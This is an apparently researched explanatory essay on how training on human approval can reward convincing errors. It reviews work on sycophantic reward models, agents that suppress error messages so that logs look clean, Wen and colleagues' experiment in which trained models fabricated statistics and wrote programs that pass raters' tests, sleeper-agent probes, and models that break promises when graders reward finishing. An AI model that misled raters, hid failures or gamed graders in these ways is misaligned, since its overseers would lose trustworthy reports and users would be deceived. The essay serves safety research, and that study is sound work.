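This differs from a majority vote. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the error is blatant. Each of the nine pairs adds 0.2 to the total, and the tenth subtracts 2.9. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward model scores correction higher. Raters who often fall for errors can still produce a sound reward model if they strongly reject the errors they do catch.

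Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The experiment can't show whether this reflects a bias of the raters or a quirk of the reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, so any bias toward agreement was usually weaker than the preference for truth.

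A learner can sometimes do better than its teachers. If the truth is a simpler pattern than the raters' mistakes, a reward model might learn the truth and treat the mistakes as noise. Researchers call this hope weak-to-strong generalization. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) distinguishes ordinary RLHF, which infers how good an outcome looks to the rater, from weak-to-strong generalization, which relies on the learner's built-in biases to recover how good the outcome really is. Those biases have to work against the data, which penalise a truthful reward model just as they penalised the honest reporter in the diamond vault. A small reward model may well fail to learn the raters' intricate mistakes, but it can easily learn that they like long, assured answers.

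Even random mistakes can strengthen this kind of bias. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels in a widely used preference dataset, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. With less information about quality, the reward model relied more on length. The effect of mistakes also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing a random 30% of the labels changed which answer the smaller of two reward models preferred in 20% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% that were hardest to judge changed it in 40%. Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on those hard cases. Developers could easily miss the damage, because reversing 10% of the labels lowered the usual accuracy measure by less than one percentage point.

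### The search and its limits

Optimization can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. A 60–40 split among raters corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Suppose raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one by this margin, the starting model gives both answers equally often, and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the wrong answer 58 times for every right one.

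The drift penalty might prevent this, and so might the policy's own limits, since training can reward only outputs that the policy actually produces. A formula from Shapira and colleagues covers both. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that have some flaw at the start. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the flawed outputs and $m_0$ its average over the rest. Under the ideal policy, the flawed share changes by

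$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, and the size also depends on how common the flaw already is. The shares below are for a persuasive trick that adds exactly two points to the score.

| Share of outputs with the trick at the start | Strict penalty ($\beta=2$) | Medium ($\beta=1$) | Loose ($\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
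| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.005% |

The penalty reduces the effect but doesn't reverse it. Shapira and colleagues prove that if flawed outputs score higher on average, even very weak optimization makes them more common. A strict penalty makes training safer, but it also reduces the improvement that the training was meant to produce.

Another experiment tested the direction of the effect by drawing many answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. In most cases the reward favoured truth, and in those cases optimization made the model more truthful.

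Strong optimization can also favour a type of answer that scores worse on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and one scores 10. With $\beta=10$, training favours correction, which has the better average. With $\beta=1$, the rare high score is enough to raise agreement from 50% to 99%. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about such outliers. If huge errors in the reward are extremely rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach any level of real value. If huge errors are more common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about wildly inflated scores but doesn't rule out a steady bonus of a point or two for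 sounding sure.

The table's bottom row supports the objection that a weak model can't find the exploits. Real training is even less likely than the formula suggests to reinforce a rare exploit, because it learns only from sampled answers. A run that samples 800,000 answers has about an 8% chance of including a trick that appears once in ten million. So a model that almost never writes a program with stored answers for the likely tests probably won't learn to write one from approval alone. But many persuasive features, such as assured sentences, invented statistics and one-sided selections of evidence, already appear in language models' answers before any feedback training, so training only has to make them more frequent.

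Models may also get better at pursuing what the grader rewards as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late copy of a model from reinforcement learning. Further training led each copy to believe either that the grader rewarded honesty or that it rewarded finishing the task. The early copy broke an explicit promise 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 40% when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The gap was much larger for the late copy, which showed a similar pattern on a task where it could falsify a log. A model like this doesn't have to discover by chance what a grader likes. But the late copy broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so the danger lies in what the grader rewards.

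### Fooling people as well as the reward model

A reward model has many weaknesses that people don't share, and optimization can exploit these as easily as the shared ones. Wu gives an extreme case in which randomly reversing half the labels left the reward model with no information about quality. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers still raised that model's scores steadily, but the answers did not improve according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Such gains appear only in the developer's measurements, as they did for the over-optimized summaries in OpenAI's early work.

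Developers read outputs, however, and fix the problems they notice. If a policy starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, they can collect new comparisons that include those outputs and train the reward model to score them lower. New comparisons can't correct the reward model's preference for convincing errors, because raters choose the answers that contain them. Each round of fixes therefore removes the exploits that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. This reply is weakest for a single run against a frozen reward model, where no such filtering happens and most of the exploits may be nonsense.

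Strictly, the argument implies only that training will produce errors that convince the raters who supplied the judgments. Those errors should fool other people only to the extent that they miss the same things as the raters. A wrong program that a rater approves after a few minutes may fail as soon as a user runs it. An essay with a slanted choice of sources could fool both the rater and the user, but an expert might notice the slant within a paragraph.

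### Being right as the easier way to win approval

A correct program passes every test a rater could think of, so a model that writes one doesn't have to anticipate the tests, as it would if it were faking. If being right is the surest way to win approval, approval training might mostly teach models to be right.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when honesty pays, with programs in place of human raters. In one of their tasks, a model had to say whether a piece of code contained a bug. Calling the code correct earned a sure payment $b$, even on buggy code, because the reward did not check that verdict. Calling it buggy earned $r$, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the code failed. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, the simple prediction is that honesty survives when

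$$p\,r > b$$

Across seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold collapsed into bluffing. But too large a reward for the honest verdict also did harm. At three times the threshold, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

A run that began slightly below the threshold could also recover if the model became more skilled. With $pr$ at 95% of $b$ on a logic puzzle, four runs all moved towards bluffing at first, then recovered and ended up giving the honest verdict in 68 to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. The model had become better at the puzzles, so its honest attempts were rewarded more often. In four control runs, the reward for honest attempts was random, with the same average at the start. Greater skill did not increase the reward in these runs, and all four collapsed. On harder puzzles, with $pr$ at 92%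 of $b$, none of three runs recovered within 160 steps.

These results support the objection in cases where a model can learn to be right quickly enough. But on one version of the logic puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state before training, and it could still identify the true verdict after the model's honesty had collapsed. This fits the claim that models withhold knowledge, though the incentive came from a program rather than a person's approval.

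But the model in this experiment had to choose between honest work and a bluff, and an answer to a human rater can combine them. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong answers that look shaky and 60% of wrong answers that look solid. A model that does its best and is right with probability $p$ wins approval at the rate

$$0.9p+0.2(1-p)\ \text{ if its errors look shaky,}\qquad 0.9p+0.6(1-p)\ \text{ if they look solid.}$$

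Making errors look convincing raises approval by $0.4(1-p)$, so the incentive shrinks as the model becomes more skilled but does not disappear. The gain is 20 percentage points for a model that is right half the time and 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

Whether people end up more misled then depends on both how many answers are wrong and how often raters approve the wrong ones. Suppose training raises the share of right answers from 50% to 70% and the false positive rate from 40% to 60%. Out of every hundred answers, raters now approve 18 wrong ones, down from 20, because there are fewer errors, even though each is harder to catch. If the share of right answers rises only to 60%, they approve 24. No general theory predicts which case will occur. The first four premises could all be true of a training run that still left people with fewer false beliefs.

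### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may misjudge an output because they lack time or expertise, or because they cannot see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study limited visibility on its own and prove how it affects an ideally trained policy. They have in mind software agents that do much of their work in the background while the rater sees only a log.

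Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ what the rater sees. The rater has a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about which events $s'$ might lie behind an observation $o$, and judges by the expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Naive RLHF treats people's choices as comparisons of true value. It therefore infers $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant) and trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under $\pi$. The developer wanted to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

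The rater can err in two directions, and each has its own average:

$$\bar E^{+}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)\big],\qquad \bar E^{-}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

$\bar E^{+}$ is the overestimation error and $\bar E^{-}$ is the underestimation error. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and its $J$ are both lower, meaning that raters underrate it less but its real value has fallen. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

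Their theorem applies when the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. In that case, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal policy.

The proof is short. For any course of events, overestimation minus underestimation equals $G_{\text{obs}}-G$, since at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

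$$\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the selected one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has risen, and less underestimation counts as overjustification because $J$ has fallen.

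In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses a further $r$. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have failed and covered up the failure. A rater who assigns probability $q$ to a cover-up values this log at $1-q(5+r)$, compared with $-4$ for a visible failure. Hiding the error therefore earns a higher rating whenever $q<5/(5+r)$. With $r=1$, the rater has to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up to rate the visible failure higher.

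A rater's suspicion can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. In another example, an agent can skip installing the package NumPy, install it quietly so that success leaves no trace in the log, or install it with a long printout that the rater dislikes. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, success earns 5 points, and a failure and the printout each subtract 1. RLHF selects the printout if the rater is less than 70% confident that silence means success, and skipping the installation if the rater is more confident than that, because silence then earns enough credit without the risk of a visible failure. RLHF doesn't select the quiet installation in either case, although it is the best policy. When Lang and colleagues trained small agents with simulated raters, the agents' behaviour switched almost exactly at the thresholds their formulas predicted.

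### A log that is always clean

A simpler example shows how much each error contributes. A rater scores a clean log at 0.8, believing it means success 80% of the time, and scores a visible failure at 0. An open policy succeeds 70% of the time and shows its failures, so its average score is $0.7\times0.8=0.56$. Another policy succeeds only 60% of the time but suppresses error messages, so its log is always clean and it scores 0.80. The table counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

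| | Open policy | Policy that suppresses errors |
|---|---|---|
| True value, $J$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average score, $J_{\text{obs}}$ | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Underestimation error | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Overestimation minus underestimation | −0.14 | 0.20 |

If these are the only two policies available, training selects the one that suppresses errors, which is clearly deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 0.14 to 0.12 and the true value falls too. But the agent has not justified its work to the rater. The underestimation error falls because the agent has fewer successes for the rater to underrate. The definitions are broader than their names suggest, so a policy can be proven to "overjustify" without trying to impress the rater.

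The policy that suppresses errors would score 0.80 no matter how often it succeeded, because the rater can't see its failures. An open policy could match that score only by never failing. If a warier rater gave a clean log only 0.5, the policy that suppresses errors would still score higher, with 0.50 against 0.35 for the open policy. The open policy would score higher only if the rater gave a visible failure a higher score than a clean log.

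A rater who knew which policy produced each log would score the open policy's clean logs at 1 and the other policy's at 0.6. The averages would then be 0.70 and 0.60, which are the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ whenever the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly, however little the rater sees. They consider this case unrealistic. The rater would also have to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training.

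A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could only partly correct for them. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings how much people prefer one kind of success to the other. In four simulated cases where naive RLHF failed, the correction found the best policy in three, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three to luck.

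### Training runs that stop early

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that unlimited comparisons come from a single rater with fixed values. This rater also weighs complete histories by their probability, which no real person does. Lang and colleagues consider this model of the rater optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. A more limiting assumption is that what the rater sees depends on what happened, and never directly on what the agent says about it. This fits a rater who checks logs or camera footage better than one who judges a chatbot mostly by its own words. As *RLHS* (2025) points out, the analysis also counts value only up to the end of the interaction, so it leaves out what happens to a user who acts on a misleading answer.

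Even if all of this holds, the theorem compares two endpoints that real training never reaches, because developers stop early, penalise drift and work with limited data. Suppose a model starts out open about its errors and succeeds 40% of the time, which scores 0.32. Training raises its success rate to 70% and its score to 0.56, but ends before the model tries suppressing an error message. Its true value has risen, and raters did not overestimate it before or after training. The incentive to hide errors existed throughout, with another 0.24 points to gain, but it had no effect on this run.

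The theorem also doesn't specify how much more often a policy misleads raters than the optimal policy does. The difference could be as small as one log in a million, or large enough that raters are misled daily. Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent, because its definition concerns only the rater's errors and the resulting score. The theorem therefore formalises the claim that approval training rewards convincing errors, but has no bearing on planned deception.

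For real runs, the equation in the proof is more useful than the theorem, because it holds for any policy, including the same model before and after training. When every output is simply right or wrong and every rater simply accepts or rejects it, the equation becomes

$$\text{approval rate}-\text{share right}=\text{share wrong but approved}-\text{share right but rejected}$$

If approval rises by ten points while correctness stays the same, raters must be approving more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Rejecting fewer right answers would be welcome, since the model would only have become better at showing that it is right.

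## The 2024 experiment on question answering and programming

To put numbers into this equation, researchers need outputs from before and after training, a reliable standard of correctness, and people who judge the outputs without access to that standard. Wen and colleagues had all three in 2024, when they trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. The study took 150 hours of human work. In all three set-ups, approval rose while correctness barely changed, and raters accepted wrong outputs far more often than before training. Other researchers later found flaws in the training code that may account for much of this, so the figures describe this experiment more reliably than they describe RLHF in general.

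### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues named the effect "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. A model shows it when training makes the model better at convincing people of wrong answers, even though its developers did not design the training to do this. In "I-Sophistry", or intended sophistry, researchers deliberately induce the misleading behaviour through their choice of reward, training examples or prompt. Both terms refer to the developers' intentions, so a model could show unintended sophistry without having any intentions of its own.

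By this standard, the earlier demonstrations of misleading models were intended. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had fine-tuned a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had shown that a model could mislead people, but in the human part of their study they instructed the model to deceive. Other failures were unintended but fooled nobody, such as a boat in a video game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly. Sceptics could therefore argue that misleading models appear only when someone sets out to make them. Wen and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary training on human approval produces.

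### Two tasks and three rewards

The questions came from a dataset of reading-comprehension problems on passages of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, report that people under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is not enough, and put human performance on the dataset at 93.5%. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the wrong one that had received the most votes. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined which answer was correct. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it.

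The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites. According to *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), they range from introductory exercises to college-level competition problems. The problems in the experiment averaged 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every one.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on 531 example answers with arguments for the question-answering task. For the programming task, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 example solutions. They then trained both models with PPO, using three different rewards.

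The task-specific reward for question answering came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and their arguments. People or GPT-4 had written the arguments, and the judges had no time limit. The general reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. The general reward is the set-up closest to common practice, because developers widely use Chatbot Arena to rank their models.

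For programming, there were not enough human judgments to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers based the reward on this habit, giving a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the starting model could pass. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' later verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two human raters and higher than the 0.49 between the full test suite and the raters.

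The programming run therefore involved no human approval during training. Its reward came from an automated grader with a blind spot that Wen and colleagues had modelled on people's. They knew in advance which errors the grader would miss, so this set-up is closer to intended sophistry than the other two. Hurried raters do have this blind spot, but the grader imitates them incompletely, because a person may distrust a program that is hard to follow, while this reward depended only on test results.

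### What the raters could do

Wen and colleagues hired 35 readers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience evaluated the programs. The researchers had already used trial rounds to remove ten other readers, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and ten other programmers, who had cheated or been very careless. The people who remained were probably harder to fool than the average contractor.

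Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read such a passage, so the readers had to search for the relevant parts or trust the argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs, though the interface stopped them from copying the code into ChatGPT. Raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and none of them judged the same question twice.

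Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Only 75% and 100% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as disagreement. A wrong answer that used to leave a rater unsure and now gets 75% therefore adds a false positive, even though the rater had never recognised the error.

The pay encouraged raters to commit themselves. A correct verdict on a question earned \$3 and anything else \$1.50. For programs, a correct verdict earned \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75%, an "unsure" earned \$2, and a mistake earned \$2 at 75% confidence and \$1 at full confidence. If a rater's verdict is right with probability $p$, the expected payments are

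$$\text{full confidence: } 1+8p,\qquad \text{75\% confidence: } 2+2p,\qquad \text{unsure: } 2$$

Full confidence paid the most whenever $p$ was above one in six, so a student who cared only about money should have claimed it every time, even when guessing. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities.

### More approval for the same number of right answers

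The table gives the changes in percentage points, and the two error measures before and after training.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | close to zero | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | close to zero | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

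Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so both versions of the model had picked the same wrong one. The raters were therefore judging two arguments for the same false conclusion, and the increase in the false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1% comes from the arguments. The comparison is less exact for programs, since two programs can fail the same problem in quite different ways.

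The samples were small. In each set-up, the two versions of the model were both right or both wrong on 200 of the 250 questions, in balanced numbers, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. With that many independent judgments, chance can easily move the difference between two rates by 13 or 14 points. The observed rises of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points are larger than that. But the same starting model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in one question-answering set-up and 46.7% in the other, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

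Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading questions, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mostly in mistakes made with 75% confidence, even though full confidence would have paid better. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

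### Which judgments changed

The table does not show how often raters approved *right* outputs, but the equation makes it possible to work this out. Let $w$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and $m$ the share that are right but rejected. The evaluation error rate $e$ is the sum of the two, while approval $a$ minus correctness $c$ is their difference:

$$e=w+m,\qquad a-c=w-m$$

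Adding and subtracting these gives the changes, marked $\Delta$, that training made:

$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta e+\Delta a-\Delta c}{2},\qquad \Delta m=\frac{\Delta e-\Delta a+\Delta c}{2}$$

With the task-specific reward, error rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0. If correctness did not change, then

$$\Delta w=\frac{15.6+6.0}{2}=10.8,\qquad \Delta m=\frac{15.6-6.0}{2}=4.8$$

These figures are shares of all outputs. If about half the answers were right, raters accepted right answers about 10 points less often than before ($4.8/0.5=9.6$) and wrong answers about 22 points more often. The second change is close to the 24.1 points measured on the narrower set. An accuracy near one half is plausible, since *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination of the code in ICLR Blogposts, reports about 52% before training and 50% after in the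 set-up with the general reward.

| Change, in points of all outputs | Task-specific reward | General reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but approved, $\Delta w$ | +10.8 | +9.3 | about +14.4 |
| Right but rejected, $\Delta m$ | +4.8 | −1.9 | about 0 |

The columns for the task-specific reward and for programs are calculated as if correctness stayed the same. If it rose by one point, half a point would move from the upper row to the lower one, which is a small difference.

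With the general reward, the share of answers that were right but rejected by raters fell by 1.9 points, but the share of right answers also fell, by 1.8 points. The share that was both right and approved therefore barely changed, and nearly all of the rise in approval came from wrong answers. The same is true of the programs. The increases in approval of 9 and 14 points in these runs were almost entirely due to raters making more mistakes.

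The task-specific result is odder, because raters' error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Before training, they approved right answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards they approved wrong answers about 17 points more often than right ones. This would not have happened if training had simply made every argument more persuasive. Raters would then have approved both right and wrong answers more often, and at worst they would have lost the ability to tell them apart. Their error rate would have approached 50%, since half the answers were right.

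The model's arguments for wrong answers may have been better than its arguments for right ones, but chance may also explain part of this. Training had changed whether the answer was right on only 50 of the 250 questions, and Wen and colleagues reweighted the judgments to correct for that. If such questions made up half of the total, those 50 judgments would count for as much as the other 200, and the error rate would be uncertain by about eight points in either direction. The 10-point drop in the acceptance of right answers could easily be due to chance. The rise in accepted wrong answers is much better supported, because it appears in all three set-ups and in the direct comparison of wrong outputs.

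### Arguments that hold together

In the examples that Wen and colleagues publish, the model states its answer in the first sentence and then argues for it. The argument comes too late to influence the answer, so training can improve the argument while the answer remains a guess.

Both versions of the model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and after training, raters found it more convincing. One question asked what redirecting funds would do for open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The starting model gave a vague and wrong explanation of how publishers might earn more. The trained model defended the same wrong answer with what looked like a quotation from the passage, including named economists, a 2006 study and a \$1.7 billion annual gain for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics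 as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics in the article".

The model also selected real text that seemed to support the wrong answer. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots, but the model argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines about their coming from the stars. As with the one-sided sources that WebGPT's developers had warned about, checking the quotation doesn't expose the error. The rater has three minutes to find the other lines, which show that the Belphins are robots.

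The starting model also sometimes contradicted itself, defending one answer at first and the other by the end, which raters noticed at once. After training, its arguments mostly stuck to one side, and the remaining errors were often a single bad step in otherwise orderly reasoning. On a question about journals that mix free and paid articles, the trained model moved from one plausible statement to the next but included a conclusion that did not follow. The rater called the logic reasonable, but immediately spotted a gap in the starting model's argument for the same answer.

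Coherent arguments, which a developer would normally welcome, did harm here because incoherence had been one of the few signs that helped a hurried reader recognise a wrong answer.

### Programs that pass the easy tests

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the rater tried, usually three to five, even though the training had not used these tests. Four of the printed examples include the share of the full test suite that each program passed.

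| Problem | Program before training | Program after training |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and counting words in a text | Passed 0% of the full suite, failed the rater's first test | Passed 26.8%, and all four of the rater's tests |
| How long winter tires last | Passed 34.2%, failed the rater's first test | Passed 44.7%, and all three of the rater's tests |
| Sums in a list of 1s and −1s | Passed 58.3%, but the rater found the faulty function | Passed 26.8%, and all of the rater's tests |
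| Fitting points to two parallel lines | Passed 58.1%, but the rater saw a missing case | Passed 32.6%, and all three of the rater's tests |

The trained program was more convincing and closer to correct on the full test suite in the top two rows, but further from correct in the bottom two. The tire program divides the number of freezing days by the number of days a set of tires lasts and rounds up, ignoring when the freezing days occur. This is a natural mistake for a beginner, and the method happens to work on simple inputs.

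The program for the parallel lines problem looks worse because it opens with a rule that prints "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points. Three is the smallest number the problem allows and an obvious size for a rater to try, but "Yes" is wrong if the points all lie on one straight line. The rule is close to the stored answer that earlier writers worried about, but a single example can't show how common such shortcuts were, or whether the starting model used them too.

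Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the raters' tests and exploit them. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that handle two easy inputs, and such programs will often handle a third. Because raters also tend to test easy inputs, the model could write programs that pass their tests without knowing anything about raters.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that divide a program into steps) and higher cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths a program can take). In the example with the list of 1s and −1s, the starting model put its main check in a separate function, where the rater found the mistake. The trained model's version had only nested loops and conditions, so the rater wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all.

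The reward did not directly favor unreadable code, so the loss of legibility must have been a side effect. One possible cause is that programs written as a tangle of special cases pass easy tests more often. Whatever the cause, the raters could no longer check the code by reading it and relied more on tests, which the model had learned to pass during training.

Raters often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. This habit also stopped working, because the trained model wrote fewer such lines. That is an improvement in itself, but it gives raters fewer clues when a program is still wrong.

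### Other explanations for the raters' mistakes

To check whether a few gullible raters had produced the result, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the model before and after training. In question answering, the rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general reward. In programming, it rose for 90%. Paired t-tests, which estimate how likely an average rise at least this large would be if training made no difference, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The effect was therefore widespread among the question-answering raters. The programming evidence is weaker, because there were only ten raters and the p-value is just below the customary limit of 0.05.

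The evidence also suggests that raters did not grow careless. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, so they spent no less time on the trained model's arguments, but they could not have spent more if they found those arguments harder to judge.

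In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded true correctness, meaning the right answer for questions and passing every test for programs. They had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, so the training code could improve a model when the reward reflected the truth. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. On the programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

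This control supports the view that the flawed rewards caused the problem, since the same algorithm did far less harm with a better reward. But the evidence from the reading questions is weaker than it looks. Rewarding only the choice of answer did not train the model to improve its arguments, and raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as disagreement, the false positive rate stays low even if raters are no better at recognising wrong answers. The comparison is fairer for programs, which have no separate argument.

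### A probe for planted flaws

If a model's internal state differed between misleading and honest outputs, developers could detect the misleading ones without relying on raters. A probe is a small classifier that looks for such a difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had built one for Hubinger's sleeper agent in 2024, using very little data. They recorded the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted one set from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's activations on it lie along that direction.

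The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent, which means it had a 99.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen flawed program above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. The probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained themselves.

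They concluded that success at detecting deliberately planted flaws is a poor guide to detecting misleading behaviour that arises by itself. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to react to a binary trigger, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, tends to separate its internal states along a straight line, which simple probes can detect. Deception that developed gradually in realistic training would probably produce a less clear separation. This is a prediction, though, and the probe's failure also has a more ordinary explanation. The sleeper agent has to detect the trigger in order to write a flawed program on cue. A model that writes a wrong program because it can't solve the problem has no such trigger to detect, so the probe may have found no sign of deception because there was none.

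### Which predictions the experiment could test

The experiment was designed to directly test one of the four claims that sceptics of approval training made before 2022, that it would produce convincing errors. Human raters judged wrong outputs to the same questions from the model before and after training, and accepted more of them after training. The experiment can't separate the mild form of the claim, that training removes flaws raters would notice, from the stronger form, that it adds something persuasive. Fewer contradictions and crashes show that training removed noticeable flaws, while authoritative statistics suggest that it also made the outputs more persuasive. Wen and colleagues describe examples of both but do not count them, and since the starting model also invented evidence, the examples alone can't settle how much each contributed.

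The programs offer partial evidence that training moved errors to inputs the raters didn't test. After training, raters' own tests caught fewer faults, while the share of programs that passed the full test suite hardly changed. The examples whose scores on the full suite fell suggest that some errors became more common on untested inputs, but other examples suggest the opposite. A proper test would count faults on simple and difficult inputs separately, for every program, before and after training.

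There is little sign that the model had any knowledge to withhold on the reading questions, where it chose between two answers and was right about half the time. It might have had some on the programming problems, since the starting model could solve about a third of them. Wen and colleagues did not check for this knowledge in another way, such as by having the trained model choose between a correct program and a wrong one. Correctness rose when they rewarded it directly, but this doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge, because it may have acquired the ability during that training.

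The experiment did not test for planned deception. The models did not write out their reasoning before they answered, and nobody checked whether they behaved differently when no one was judging them. Because the models were so small, the lack of such tests is a minor limitation.

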